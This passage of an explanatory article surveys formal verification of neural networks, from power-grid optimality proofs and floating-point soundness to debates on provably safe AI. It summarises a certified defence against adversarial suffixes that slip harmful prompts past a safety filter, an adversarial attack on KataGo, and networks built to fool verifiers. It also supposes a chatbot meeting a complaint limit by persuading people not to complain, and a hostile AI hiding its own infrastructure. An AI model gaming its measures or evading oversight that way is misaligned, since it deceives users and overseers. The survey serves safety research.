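NP-completeness means that no fast method is likely to work for every network and property, but it does not rule out a fast proof for a particular network. One of the competition's benchmarks consists of 100 random 3-SAT problems, with up to 100 variables each, translated into networks much as described above. Four tools settled all of them correctly, so the translation doesn't by itself make a query too hard to settle, though other formulas of similar size could be much harder.

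A trained network may also be far from the worst case for verification. If the correct label leads by a wide margin, even a loose bound can prove robustness. Certified training deliberately moves a network further from that worst case.

Kaulen's six classifiers show how quickly this advantage can shrink. His basic network for the ten-category CIFAR-10 dataset, tested with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value, classified 83.5% of ordinary images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 66.0%, and 6.6% of queries timed out. A wider version classified slightly more images correctly (85.4%), but the share proved robust fell to 60.3% and timeouts rose to 14.3%. Some of the unsolved properties may well be true. The basic design, tested with changes of up to 8/255, classified only 57.2% correctly and was provably robust on 35.5%, even though timeouts were rare.

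### What has anyone proved about language models?

Language models have many times more weights than VGGNet-16, and they are transformers, which are hard to verify even when small. Their inputs are also discrete tokens rather than smoothly varying numbers, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. Their answers are hard to verify too, because a tiny change in the scores can change one token and everything generated after it.

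**Worst-case proofs** mostly concern small classifiers. In the safeNLP benchmark, the language model Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the researchers reduce to 30. A separate network with one hidden layer of 128 units then classifies the list. One version has to recognise people asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other has to recognise medical questions. The researchers reword each sentence in several ways, draw the smallest box containing the resulting lists, treated as points in 30-dimensional space, and ask whether the classifier labels every point in the box correctly.

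α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 queries in 2026, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to 662. Even the successful proofs cover only the small classifier. A new rewording could fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any real sentence. Still, a proved classifier could screen messages before they reach a larger model, as the benchmark's proposers suggest.

Shi and colleagues published the first robustness verifier for transformers in 2020 and tested it on sentiment classifiers, which judge whether a text is positive or negative. In 2026, Duong, Le and Nguyen proposed ZonoGPT, a step towards using zonotopes to verify large GPT models. Bounding a model's scores for the next token would still be much easier than bounding the meaning of a long answer.

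**Proofs about bounded prompt sets** can work without analysing the weights. If ten words in a prompt each have five permitted alternatives, there are about 9.8 million versions. Checking a model with fixed settings on every version gives a proof for that set. For some sets, a proof doesn't require checking every prompt. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar et al., 2023) considers attackers who add up to d tokens to the end of a harmful prompt to get it past a safety filter. Its method runs the filter on the full prompt and on versions with the last 1, 2, …, d tokens removed, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

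One of these d + 1 versions is the original harmful prompt, so if the filter recognises the original, no added ending of up to d tokens can get it through. This guarantee holds without any analysis of the filter's weights. It doesn't cover harmful prompts that the filter misses even without an added ending, or what the language model writes.

**Statistical certificates** scale to the largest models because they only need samples of the output. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (2024), Chaudhary and colleagues draw prompts from a stated distribution and compute high-confidence bounds on the probability of an unbiased response. The calculation is similar to the one for the 1,000 delivery problems in the first section. The bounds may not hold for prompts chosen by an attacker, since these aren't drawn at random from that distribution. Even a failure rate of one in a million can mean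 many failures a day for a model with enough users.

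## How far from the optimum can a trained solver fall?

The competition's power-grid queries cover only physical limits. A verifier can also assess cost by searching for the problem on which the network's answer is furthest from the optimum. For some power-grid networks, researchers have found this worst case exactly, and it is often many times worse than the average.

### The optimality verification problem

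Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, give the task a precise form. Let v(x) be the lowest cost of any feasible solution to problem x. The optimality verification problem is to find

> the maximum, over all x in X, of cost(x, f(x)) − v(x).

If this maximum is at most ε and the network's answers are always feasible, the network satisfies the optimality claim from the first section.

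Suppose a grid has two power stations, each able to produce up to 100 megawatts (MW). The first charges 20 euros per megawatt-hour and the second charges 50. Demand d lies between 80 and 120 MW, so the best plan uses the second station only for demand above 100 MW. A network might instead learn to use the second station for half of the demand above 80 MW and the first for the rest. Its plan is optimal at d = 80 and d = 120, and furthest from optimal at d = 100, where it takes 10 MW from the second station although the first could meet all the demand. This raises the cost from the optimal 2,000 euros an hour to 2,300, a gap of 15%.

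In a real grid, v(x) has no convenient formula, so the verifier faces one optimisation inside another.

Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, and Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, wrote this out as a two-level problem:

> Maximise cost(x, f(x)) − cost(x, y*) over x in X, where y* minimises cost(x, y) over all y in F(x).

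Their networks solve DC optimal power flow, which means finding the cheapest combination of power station outputs under a linear approximation of how electricity flows. Because this is a linear programme, a list of conditions that only an optimum meets can replace the inner minimisation. The solution must be feasible, the dual values must be valid, and each inequality must either hold with equality or have a dual value of zero. In the two-station grid, the first station has spare capacity at d = 90, so the dual value of its limit is zero. At d = 110 it runs at full capacity, and the dual value is 30 euros, the saving from one more megawatt of cheap capacity.

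Each of these either-or conditions needs its own yes-or-no variable, on top of those that encode the network's ReLUs. A large grid has thousands of such conditions.

### Why any feasible solution will do

Chen and colleagues found that the inner minimisation is unnecessary. Their compact formulation is:

> Maximise cost(x, f(x)) − cost(x, y) over x in X and y in F(x).

For a fixed problem x, the network's cost is constant, so the difference is largest when cost(x, y) is smallest, which happens when y is an optimum. This largest difference is the network's gap on x, so maximising over x gives the same worst case as the two-level problem.

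In the two-station grid, the verifier could pick d = 100 and a feasible plan that takes 5 MW from the second station. That plan costs only 150 euros less than the network's. Reducing the 5 MW to zero raises the difference to 300 euros, so maximising the difference finds the optimal plan without a constraint that requires the plan to be optimal.

The compact form also works for problems with whole-number choices, such as packing a knapsack, where the two-level method fails. These problems have no simple list of conditions that identifies an optimum, but it is still easy to check that a solution is feasible.

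The shortcut depends on the verifier's objective favouring a low-cost y. Venzke and colleagues also bounded how far the network's planned outputs can be from the optimal ones. That calculation must keep the inner minimisation, because a verifier free to choose any feasible plan would pick a distant one, whether or not it was optimal.

### The first proved gaps

Venzke and colleagues let each load on the grid vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. They solved 100,000 sample problems to train and test small networks with three hidden layers of 50 units each. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis used the same load ranges, but with layers of 20 units and fewer solved problems. The table gives the results for their ordinary networks. A bus is a junction in the grid.

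| Study | Buses | Average gap on test problems | Largest gap among all samples | Proved worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venzke and colleagues | 39 | 0.00% | 0.6% | 3.1% |
| Venzke and colleagues | 57 | −0.01% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Venzke and colleagues | 118 | 0.00% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis | 39 | 0.15% | not reported | 10% |
| Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis | 118 | 0.65% | not reported | 13% |
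| Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis | 162 | 0.45% | not reported | 58% |

The 2021 study used smaller networks and smaller training sets, which may explain much of the difference between the two. Even in the better results, the proved worst-case gap on 57 buses was about eight times the largest gap found in 100,000 samples.

A gap can only be negative if the answer is infeasible, like the 13-minute van route that left out a customer. Nothing stopped these networks from breaking limits. On the 118-bus grid, the proved worst case in the 2020 study exceeded a generator's limits by 998 MW, almost a quarter of the grid's maximum load. The cost figures in the table are not strictly optimality gaps, since some of the answers they cover are infeasible.

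Sampling missed the worst cases partly because they lay at the edge of the input range. The 118-bus grid has 99 loads. If a failure occurs only when each load is in one particular tenth of its range, each independent uniform sample has a 10⁻⁹⁹ probability of hitting it. Venzke and colleagues therefore proposed training on a wider range than the network will receive in use. When they narrowed the verified range from 60–100% to 68–92% without changing the networks, every worst-case figure for the three grids in the table fell to less than a fifth of its original value.

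Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis instead changed the training loss to penalise any departure from the conditions that identify an optimum. The worst-case gap fell from 10% to 9% on the 39-bus grid and from 13% to 7% on the 118-bus grid. They report that the gap improved on all three grids, but their table shows an increase from 58% to 69% on the 162-bus grid.

Exact verification was slow even though both studies used small networks. Venzke and colleagues needed about 26 minutes for the 118-bus grid, and could not determine the gap for the 162-bus or 300-bus grids within three hours.

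### Larger grids

The proxies that Chen and colleagues verified always return feasible answers. A final stage clips each station's output to its limits, then raises or lowers all the outputs by the same amount, clipping again where necessary, until supply equals demand. A feasible answer can overload a power line, but this adds a heavy penalty to the cost, so the gaps below may consist largely of penalties rather than fuel costs.

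The input set is smaller than in the earlier studies. Total demand can rise or fall by a chosen percentage, labelled "load variation" in the table, and each load can deviate by a further 5% of its reference value.

| Buses | Load variation | Time for the compact form | Worst-case gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 20% | 0.5 seconds | $3,837 |
| 118 | 20% | 59 seconds | $69,109 |
| 300 | 2% | 7 minutes | $572,464 |
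| 300 | 5% | 2.9 hours | $651,164 |
| 300 | 20% | unsettled after 6 hours | between $0.65 million and $9.3 million |
| 1,354 | 20% | unsettled after 6 hours | between $0.58 million and $236 million |

In the unsettled cases, the lower figure comes from an actual problem on which the network does that badly, and the upper figure is a proved limit. For 300 buses at 20%, the solver's search found a gap of only about $583,000, but the true figure must be at least $651,164 because the 20% range includes every problem in the 5% range.

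On 1,354 buses the two figures differ by a factor of about 400, so the proof gives almost no information about how the proxy would perform. Even with the load variation reduced to zero, leaving only the 5% deviations of individual loads, the ceiling was $26 million and the demonstrated gap was about $0.38 million. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to loose linear relaxations, which also limit verifiers on image classifiers.

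The compact form saves a lot of computation. On 1,354 buses it needs 1,353 yes-or-no variables, compared with 7,281 for the two-level form. On 300 buses at 2% variation, it took 421 seconds instead of 1,303. But a threefold speedup does little to offset growth like the twenty-five-fold rise in time between the 2% and 5% rows.

### Searching for bad problems

The lower figures can come from a much faster method. Chen and colleagues start from some problem x and repeatedly change it in the direction that increases the gap most steeply. This is gradient ascent on the problem, with the network's weights held fixed.

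The search needs the slope of v(x), but computing it exactly would require solving a new optimisation problem at every step. For these linear programmes, the optimal cost is a convex function of demand, so its tangents never rise above it. The dual values of a solved problem give the tangent at that problem's demand. In the two-station grid, solving the problem at d = 90 gives the tangent 20d, and solving it at d = 110 gives 50d − 3,000. The higher of these two lines equals the optimal cost at every demand from 80 to 120 MW. For the real grids, the researchers used the solutions to 50,000 problems in the same way.

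On 300 buses at 1% variation, this search found a gap of $562,348 in seven seconds. The exact method took 166 seconds to prove that the worst case is $564,263. On 1,354 buses at 20% variation, the search found a gap of $571,253 in 76 seconds, while the exact solver on its own had reached only $359,722 after six hours.

The search can also find a gap far below the true worst case. On the 118-bus grid at 20%, the largest gap it found was $6,049, less than a tenth of the proved worst case of $69,109. Nobody knows which of these results the 1,354-bus grid resembles, so its true worst case could be far above the $0.58 million in the table.

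### A packing problem

Chen and colleagues also verified a proxy for the knapsack problem, which limits the total weight of the packed items. The network scores each item, and a fixed procedure then packs items from the highest score down until the next one doesn't fit.

The training target for an item's score is its value divided by its weight. Even a network that learned this target perfectly could return a poor packing. Suppose the weight limit is 10 kilograms and there are two items, a light one that weighs 1 kilogram and is worth 2 euros, and a heavy one that weighs 10 kilograms and is worth 10 euros. Their scores are 2 and 1, so the procedure packs the light item first, finds that the heavy one no longer fits, and stops with 2 euros instead of 10. More training would not fix this, because the fault is in the design.

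With 10 items, the verifier determined the worst case in under a second even when the values and the weight limit could vary by 20%. With 50 items, it took about 11 minutes at 10% variation and ran out of time at 20%. With 80 items, it took 100 minutes at 5% and ran out of time at 10%. One reason is that the encoding uses a yes-or-no variable for every pairing of an item with a position in the sorted order, which makes 6,400 variables for 80 items.

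The published results include a "Gap" column with entries as high as 1,350%. The paper doesn't define the term, but the gap is zero whenever the solver finished and positive only when it ran out of time. It is almost certainly the distance between the solver's upper and lower bounds on the answer, not the proxy's error. A zero therefore means that the solver found the exact worst case, but the paper doesn't report how large that worst case is.

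### How much does a bad worst case matter?

Klamkin and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues for the contrast, mentioned in the first section, between average gaps under 1% and worst cases above 100%. Chen and colleagues report their gaps in dollars and do not give the optimal costs needed to convert them to percentages, so readers cannot check the 100% figure against their tables. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis give the clearest published percentages. On their 162-bus network, the average gap was 0.45% and the proved worst case was 58%, more than a hundred times as large.

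Klamkin and colleagues infer from such results that if almost every proxy has a terrible worst case, using verification to decide which proxies to deploy will lead to "overly pessimistic conclusions", and that it is better to check each answer as it arrives.

They have a point, because a worst-case gap doesn't show how often similar gaps occur. But the rarity of a bad case under independent random loads is weak reassurance, because real loads move together. A heatwave can push most of them towards the top of their range on the same afternoon, which independent sampling would almost never do. Whether the worst case matters depends on which combinations of loads the grid can experience, and a verifier can account for this only if X describes those combinations.

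### Work since 2024

More recent work on larger and more realistic grids has concentrated on feasibility. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) used the full equations for alternating current instead of the linear approximation, on grids of 57 to 793 buses. They added CROWN's bounds on the worst constraint violations to the training loss, a form of certified training. For one kind of network on the 793-bus grid, this reduced the proved bound on the worst voltage violation from 53 times the normal voltage to 0.35 times.

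The first of these figures shows how loose a bound can be, since the same network's largest violation on 5,000 test problems was 0.01 times the normal voltage. After the new training, the proved limit was much lower, but the largest observed violation rose slightly, to 0.05. Giraud and colleagues say that even 0.35 may be too high for such networks to be widely used.

The reported costs are only averages over test problems, and each network's average came within about 4% of a conventional solver's. The full equations make the problem non-convex, so the solver's answer may be only a local optimum. In that case, the network's gap from the global optimum would be larger than the measured gap.

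Li, Klamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Tightening Optimality Gap with Confidence through Conformal Prediction*, replace worst-case proof with a more informative estimate. Because a valid lower bound can be very loose, their method uses solved problems to learn where the optimum usually lies between that bound and the objective value of a known solution.

Suppose a new problem has a proved lower bound of 100 and a feasible solution with an objective value of 120. The gap is then proved to be at most 20. If the optimum was between 12 and 18 above the lower bound in 90% of comparable solved problems, the method in its simplest form would estimate an optimum between 112 and 118, and so a gap between 2 and 8. Such intervals are guaranteed to contain the true optimum for at least the chosen share of new problems from the same distribution. This guarantee holds on average over problems, so the intervals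 can fail more often on an unusual group, such as days of extreme demand.

### Chess endgames and Nim

Board games offer another way to compare trained systems with perfect play. Chess tablebases, computed by working backwards from the end of the game, list the correct result of every position with up to seven pieces. A move is a mistake if it turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. For a small endgame, one can check a network on every position and so prove how well it plays rather than estimate it.

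*On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2021) compared Leela Chess Zero with tablebases. The network made mistakes even in endgames with very few pieces, and adding its usual tree search reduced the mistakes but did not eliminate them. Leela has since moved to much stronger transformer networks, so these error rates are out of date. But the comparison shows that a program can play far better than any human and still fall short of perfect play in positions whose answers are known.

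In Nim, a simple rule gives perfect play at any size. Players take turns removing one or more objects from a single heap, and whoever takes the last object wins. To find the best move, write the heap sizes in binary and count the ones in each column. The player to move is losing if every count is even, and otherwise can win by making them all even. Heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101. Only the middle column has an odd count, so the winning move is to take two objects from the heap of 3, which leaves 001, 100 and 101.

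Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained AlphaZero-style systems, which learn by playing against themselves, on Nim. The systems learned small boards, but their progress slowed dramatically as the boards grew. The difficulty is in learning the rule for who is winning. If you hide one heap, the others usually give no clue about who is winning, so a network gains little from learning part of the pattern. The limits on single-pass computation don't explain the slowdown, because shallow threshold circuits can check whether a count is even.

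### Go, where nobody knows the best move

No tablebase exists for Go on a full board, so researchers have looked for mistakes by training opponents to cause them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang and colleagues trained a network to play against a fixed copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The network won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it did not play Go well in general. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then captured the ring because KataGo failed to detect the threat in time. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help.

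KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others: repeated training against new attackers, and a different network architecture. Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but none withstood a new opponent trained to beat that defence. Later programs may be harder to exploit.

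The defeats prove that KataGo doesn't always play optimally. Under the usual scoring, Go has no draws, so one side must have a winning strategy from the start, and a program that loses with both colours must have turned a winning position into a losing one at least once. But the defeats don't show how many of KataGo's other moves are mistakes. In a game it wins against an ordinary opponent, it may have made several errors that neither player noticed, and we have no record of optimal play that would let us count them.

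## What does a successful verification proof leave unproved?

For some small power-grid neural networks, verifiers have proved exactly how far the answers can be from the optimum. Such a proof treats the network as a mathematical formula, but a grid operator would run it as a program on a particular computer and send its output to real power stations. The proof applies to those power stations only if the computer evaluates the formula accurately enough, the verifier made no mistake, the specification captures what the operator cares about, and the real grid behaves like its model.

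### Rounding and the order of operations

Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of digits. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 1 and −1,000. If it starts with 1,000 + 1, it rounds 1,001 to 1,000 and ends with a total of 0. If it starts with 1,000 − 1,000, the total is 1. The standard 32-bit number format has the same problem with 16,777,216 in place of 1,000.

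Each layer of a network adds up many products, in an order that depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the network handles at once. A graphics processor may split a long sum into parts that it computes in parallel, so the order can even change from one run to the next.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) therefore distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output that exact arithmetic would give, and practically sound if they contain every output that the network can produce on the computer that runs it. In the example, a verifier that starts with 1,000 − 1,000 gets an interval containing only 1. This is the exact total, so the interval is correct in theory, but it misses the 0 that another computer would return.

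Szász and colleagues proved that interval arithmetic is practically sound if it uses the same number format, rounding and order of operations as the deployed network. If that order can vary, the interval may miss a possible output. CROWN and zonotopes have the same weakness, because for a simple sum of constants they work much like interval arithmetic.

The researchers then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on networks designed to behave differently on different computers. With the same weights, one of these networks classified 98.11% of test digits correctly in some computing environments and 0.11% in others. All ten configurations failed on at least two of the four kinds of network tested.

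Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a network like this, so the result matters most to someone who receives a network from a supplier they don't trust. But the underlying problem can also affect networks built without malicious intent. Szász and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Shanmugavelu and colleagues caused misclassifications just by changing the order of operations.

One remedy is to fix the order of operations on the deployed computer and have the verifier follow it exactly. Another is to model the rounding. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) defines 32-bit arithmetic bit by bit, including special values such as infinity, so a proof can refer to the numbers a program would actually compute. It also has a simpler model that treats each operation as an exact calculation followed by rounding, and adds up the largest errors this can cause. If those errors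 total at most 0.001, and a proof shows the exact output is at least 0.01 above a threshold, rounding cannot push the output below that threshold.

The bit-level model is very slow. One stage of an experiment with a neural controller took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python and about 1,212 seconds in the model. The proof also assumes that the real processor matches the model, so someone has to establish that separately.

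### Mistakes in the verifier

Verifiers are complicated programs, and a bug can make one report a false property as proved. If no tool finds a counterexample, the error may go unnoticed, as with the ViT benchmark. SoundnessBench avoids this problem by testing verifiers on networks with planted counterexamples that attacks rarely find. A verifier that reports a property as proved despite a planted counterexample must be wrong, but one that passes the benchmark could still have other bugs.

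In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built a network that exploits rounding errors in the external optimisation software that some verifiers use. Four years later, three of the verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested on this network still gave wrong results.

A verifier can instead return a certificate for a simpler program to check, as LEDA's algorithms do. In the earlier α,β-CROWN example, one of the four cases had x ≥ 0.5 and f = x − 0.4, and the verifier had to show that f was positive. The certificate for this case is the number β = 1. The checker subtracts 1·(x − 0.5) from f, gets 0.1, and accepts the case. It must also confirm that the cases together cover every input. The verifier Marabou can produce proofs of this general kind.

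TorchLean puts the network inside Lean, a proof assistant where people write definitions and proofs and a small program called the kernel checks every step. This also addresses a problem with exporting networks for verification. Developers usually train a network in one program and export it to a file, and the verifier reads only the file. Some export tools create this file by running the network once and recording its operations. If the sample input is a daytime photograph, the file may omit a branch that the network uses only for night photographs, and the verifier would then prove something about a different network.

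TorchLean uses the same definition of a network to run it, train it and prove things about it. An outside verifier can still do the hard search. It supplies its bounds and its α and β values, and a program written in Lean recomputes each step before accepting them.

George and colleagues tried this on 30 competition queries about networks that read handwritten digits. TorchLean's own methods proved 6 of them. An outside program found strong enough bounds for 13, but these count as checked only once Lean has replayed them. TorchLean is therefore well behind the best verifiers in what it can prove, and its users must still trust several things:

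- The Lean kernel has to be correct, and so do the axioms it starts from.
- The checks on the digit queries used Lean's fast built-in floating-point numbers, which the kernel cannot reason about.
- A separate script converts the network and the property into a format that Lean can read.
- On a graphics processor, the network runs on outside code. Developers can test whether this code matches the definition in Lean, but nobody has proved that it does.
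- For functions such as exponentials, TorchLean can use bounds from an outside numerical library.

### A verified network inside a larger proof

In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) show how a proof about a network can become part of a proof about a whole system. Their network chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. Every 12 hours, the network receives the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and outputs a dose. They aim to prove that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit S, however many doses the patient receives.

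A verifier that followed the doses one by one could not prove this, because its errors would build up and the number of doses has no limit. Sirman and colleagues instead found a condition on a single dose. Let c be the concentration just before a dose, f(c) the dose that the network chooses, and p the largest rise in concentration that one unit of the drug can cause. The condition is

c + p·f(c) ≤ S.

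If S is 20, c is 14 and p is 2, the network may give at most 3 units. If the concentration has fallen to 9 by the next dose, the network may give up to 5.5 units.

The rest of the proof is an induction over doses. Doses must be far enough apart that each one reaches its peak before the next. The drug left from earlier doses can then only decline, so the total never rises above c + p·f(c), which is at most S. Marabou checks the condition on the network for every adult in a stated range of ages, weights and symptoms. The proof assistant Rocq checks the induction, and the language Vehicle translates the condition for both programs.

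Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom, so a bug in Marabou or in Vehicle's translation could invalidate the whole proof. Marabou also can't handle one type of inequality in the condition, so close to the limit Sirman and colleagues require only that the dose is tiny, and treat it as zero.

The medical model simplifies the body to a single container and assumes that the patient swallows the drug, but hospitals normally give vancomycin for severe infections through a drip because the gut absorbs very little of it. The value of p also depends on constants that differ between patients. If the drug spreads through a smaller volume than the constants imply, each dose raises the concentration by more than p allows, and the patient can exceed the limit even though the proof is correct.

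### What the specification leaves out

Vancomycert's theorem sets only an upper limit on the drug's concentration, so a network that gave almost no drug would satisfy it and leave the infection untreated. Sirman and colleagues trained their network on simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it treats them, since they wanted only to demonstrate the method. The theorem's formula for the total concentration also includes only the recorded doses, so it leaves out any drug already in the blood before the first one, though the same argument could probably be extended to cover it.

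Robustness proofs have a different gap, because they cover only small regions around chosen inputs. For a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, where each pixel may change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the region fills at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸, of the space of possible images. Even 10,000 such regions cover almost none of it. This fraction exaggerates the problem, since most of the space is meaningless noise, but moving the digit sideways by one pixel is normally enough to leave the region. An operator could run the verifier on every new image, but a successful proof would show only that similar images get the same label, which could still be wrong.

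Some properties have no agreed formal statement. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) consider the requirement that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who receives it and what they do next, so a precise statement would need a detailed model of the world. People also disagree about borderline cases. One could instead require that the chatbot never gives advice it "believes" is harmful, but there is no reliable way to read a network's beliefs.

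A measurable substitute for harm may work until a system optimises it. For instance, if the specification limits the number of complaints, a chatbot could meet it by persuading people not to complain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once it becomes a target.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do. They suggest using AI to propose specifications and to find cases where two candidates differ. They also note that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. For example, one can define a collision by the positions of the car and the pedestrian, even though nobody can define what a pedestrian looks like in pixels.

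### Proposals for much stronger guarantees

Some researchers want to extend proofs from networks and programs to the effects that AI systems have on the world. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that this is the only way to guarantee control over an AI more capable than people. No system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem, and checking a proof takes little computation. They propose hardware that operates only after checking a proof of safety. A DNA synthesis machine, for example, would make a sequence only after checking such a proof, and a computer chip would run only certified programs. An untrusted AI could then write the programs and proofs.

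They do not expect to verify large neural networks in this way, because the inner workings of language models seem "far too messy". Instead, AI would discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary code with proofs attached. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes what he calls a toy example, a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool turned the network's algorithm into Python code, and the researchers then proved the code correct for all numbers.

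Dalrymple and colleagues describe a broader family of methods with three components. A world model represents mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm, and the world model may include uncertainty about its own accuracy.

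Even a small uncertainty about the model can greatly weaken a guarantee that covers many steps. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that one should expect the system to meet its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, that lower bound is only about 37%, even though the proof is exact.

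The model can cover everything people might do instead of predicting what they will do. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe in every case. For example, a car's model might allow the driver ahead to brake at any rate up to some physical maximum. But if the model allows too wide a range of behaviour, the car may be unable to guarantee safety unless it stays parked.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this work among its research areas but notes that models with formal guarantees remain difficult to build.

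### Objections and replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson doubts that formal verification will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers formally verified software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but their proofs did not cover the physical landing. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of it.

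Omohundro replied in the comments on Dickson's essay that physicists already know the laws behind everyday events, and that engineers have precise models of fluids, materials and circuits. He added that engineers can design systems whose safety can be proved, just as programmers can write code that is easy to verify. Another commenter objected that these models rely heavily on experiments, and that nobody could work out from basic physics alone how water freezes under high pressure. Omohundro's argument is much more convincing for a lock or a computer chip, which engineers can redesign, than for a human body or an economy.

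Dickson's main example of a system too complex to model is biology. He argues that proving a new DNA sequence harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a whole human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell's life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, suggests that the proposal would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

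A comment published with Dickson's essay calls this a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest the narrower goal of building a machine that provably cannot make the pathogens on a given list. That seems far more achievable, since it mainly requires comparing sequences with the list. But the machine could still make a dangerous pathogen that nobody had listed.

A similar problem arises with software. One commenter accepts that a program could carry a proof that it will never misuse its own memory. But proving that it will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server would require a description of every server it might contact. Omohundro proposes securing the infrastructure instead. If the server's owner proves that no sequence of messages can break the server's security, nobody has to prove that each program contacting it is harmless to it. When another commenter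 pointed out that a hostile AI might build its own infrastructure in a hidden location, Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem.

Dickson and Omohundro also disagreed about how much AI itself would help. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at a PhD level by 2026, and AI systems do now write long machine-checked proofs. Dickson had accepted that AI would probably help with proofs. He doubted that it would soon help enough with building the models and measuring the world, and better theorem proving does not settle that question.

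Dickson's last objection is that a buyer cannot easily tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them. The machine might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden modification, and the user of an online chatbot can't inspect the machine at all. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. They propose building up from simple components that each have their own proof, including sensors that erase their secret keys if anyone tampers with them. Dickson thinks guarantees about physical systems would still require continuous inspection.

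### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The largest test of these ideas described here is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan, published in 2024, was to demonstrate AI with mathematical safety guarantees in areas such as managing power grids, and so build support for a rule that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

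The programme has since changed direction twice. In November 2025, it cancelled a planned strand of machine-learning research. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI was improving faster than he had expected, and that many of the abilities the strand was meant to develop would therefore soon arrive anyway. ARIA moved the strand's £18 million to general tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped the next funding round for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, though existing projects could finish.

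Nora Ammann has taken over as director, and Dalrymple is now an adviser. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. She also expects that as AI takes over more of the proof work, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. She thinks existing cryptographic methods are relevant to Dickson's question of whether a proof belongs to a particular machine, but that they need further work.

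ARIA's plan still includes proofs about physical systems as a later aim, and ARIA did not say that such proofs had failed. But cybersecurity is an easier place to start, because a program's behaviour is much simpler to model than a power grid's. There is also a precedent in HACMS, an earlier US military research programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter with people on board. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can make such proofs practical for widely used software and hardware. The programme ends in late 2027.

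## Can understanding a network's internals make proofs possible?

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN work from a network's weights without using any knowledge of what the network has learned. Such knowledge could make proofs much shorter. If a network runs a simple algorithm with small errors, it is enough to prove that the algorithm is right and that the errors are too small to change the answer. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to recover such algorithms from trained weights, as they did with the Sokoban network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether such explanations make proofs shorter.

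### A network that finds the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from different random starting weights, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. This is a very simple optimisation problem, so a network's accuracy is the share of problems on which it finds the optimum. The average accuracy was 99.92%. Each network has a single attention layer and no ReLUs. It scores every possible answer and outputs the one with the highest score.

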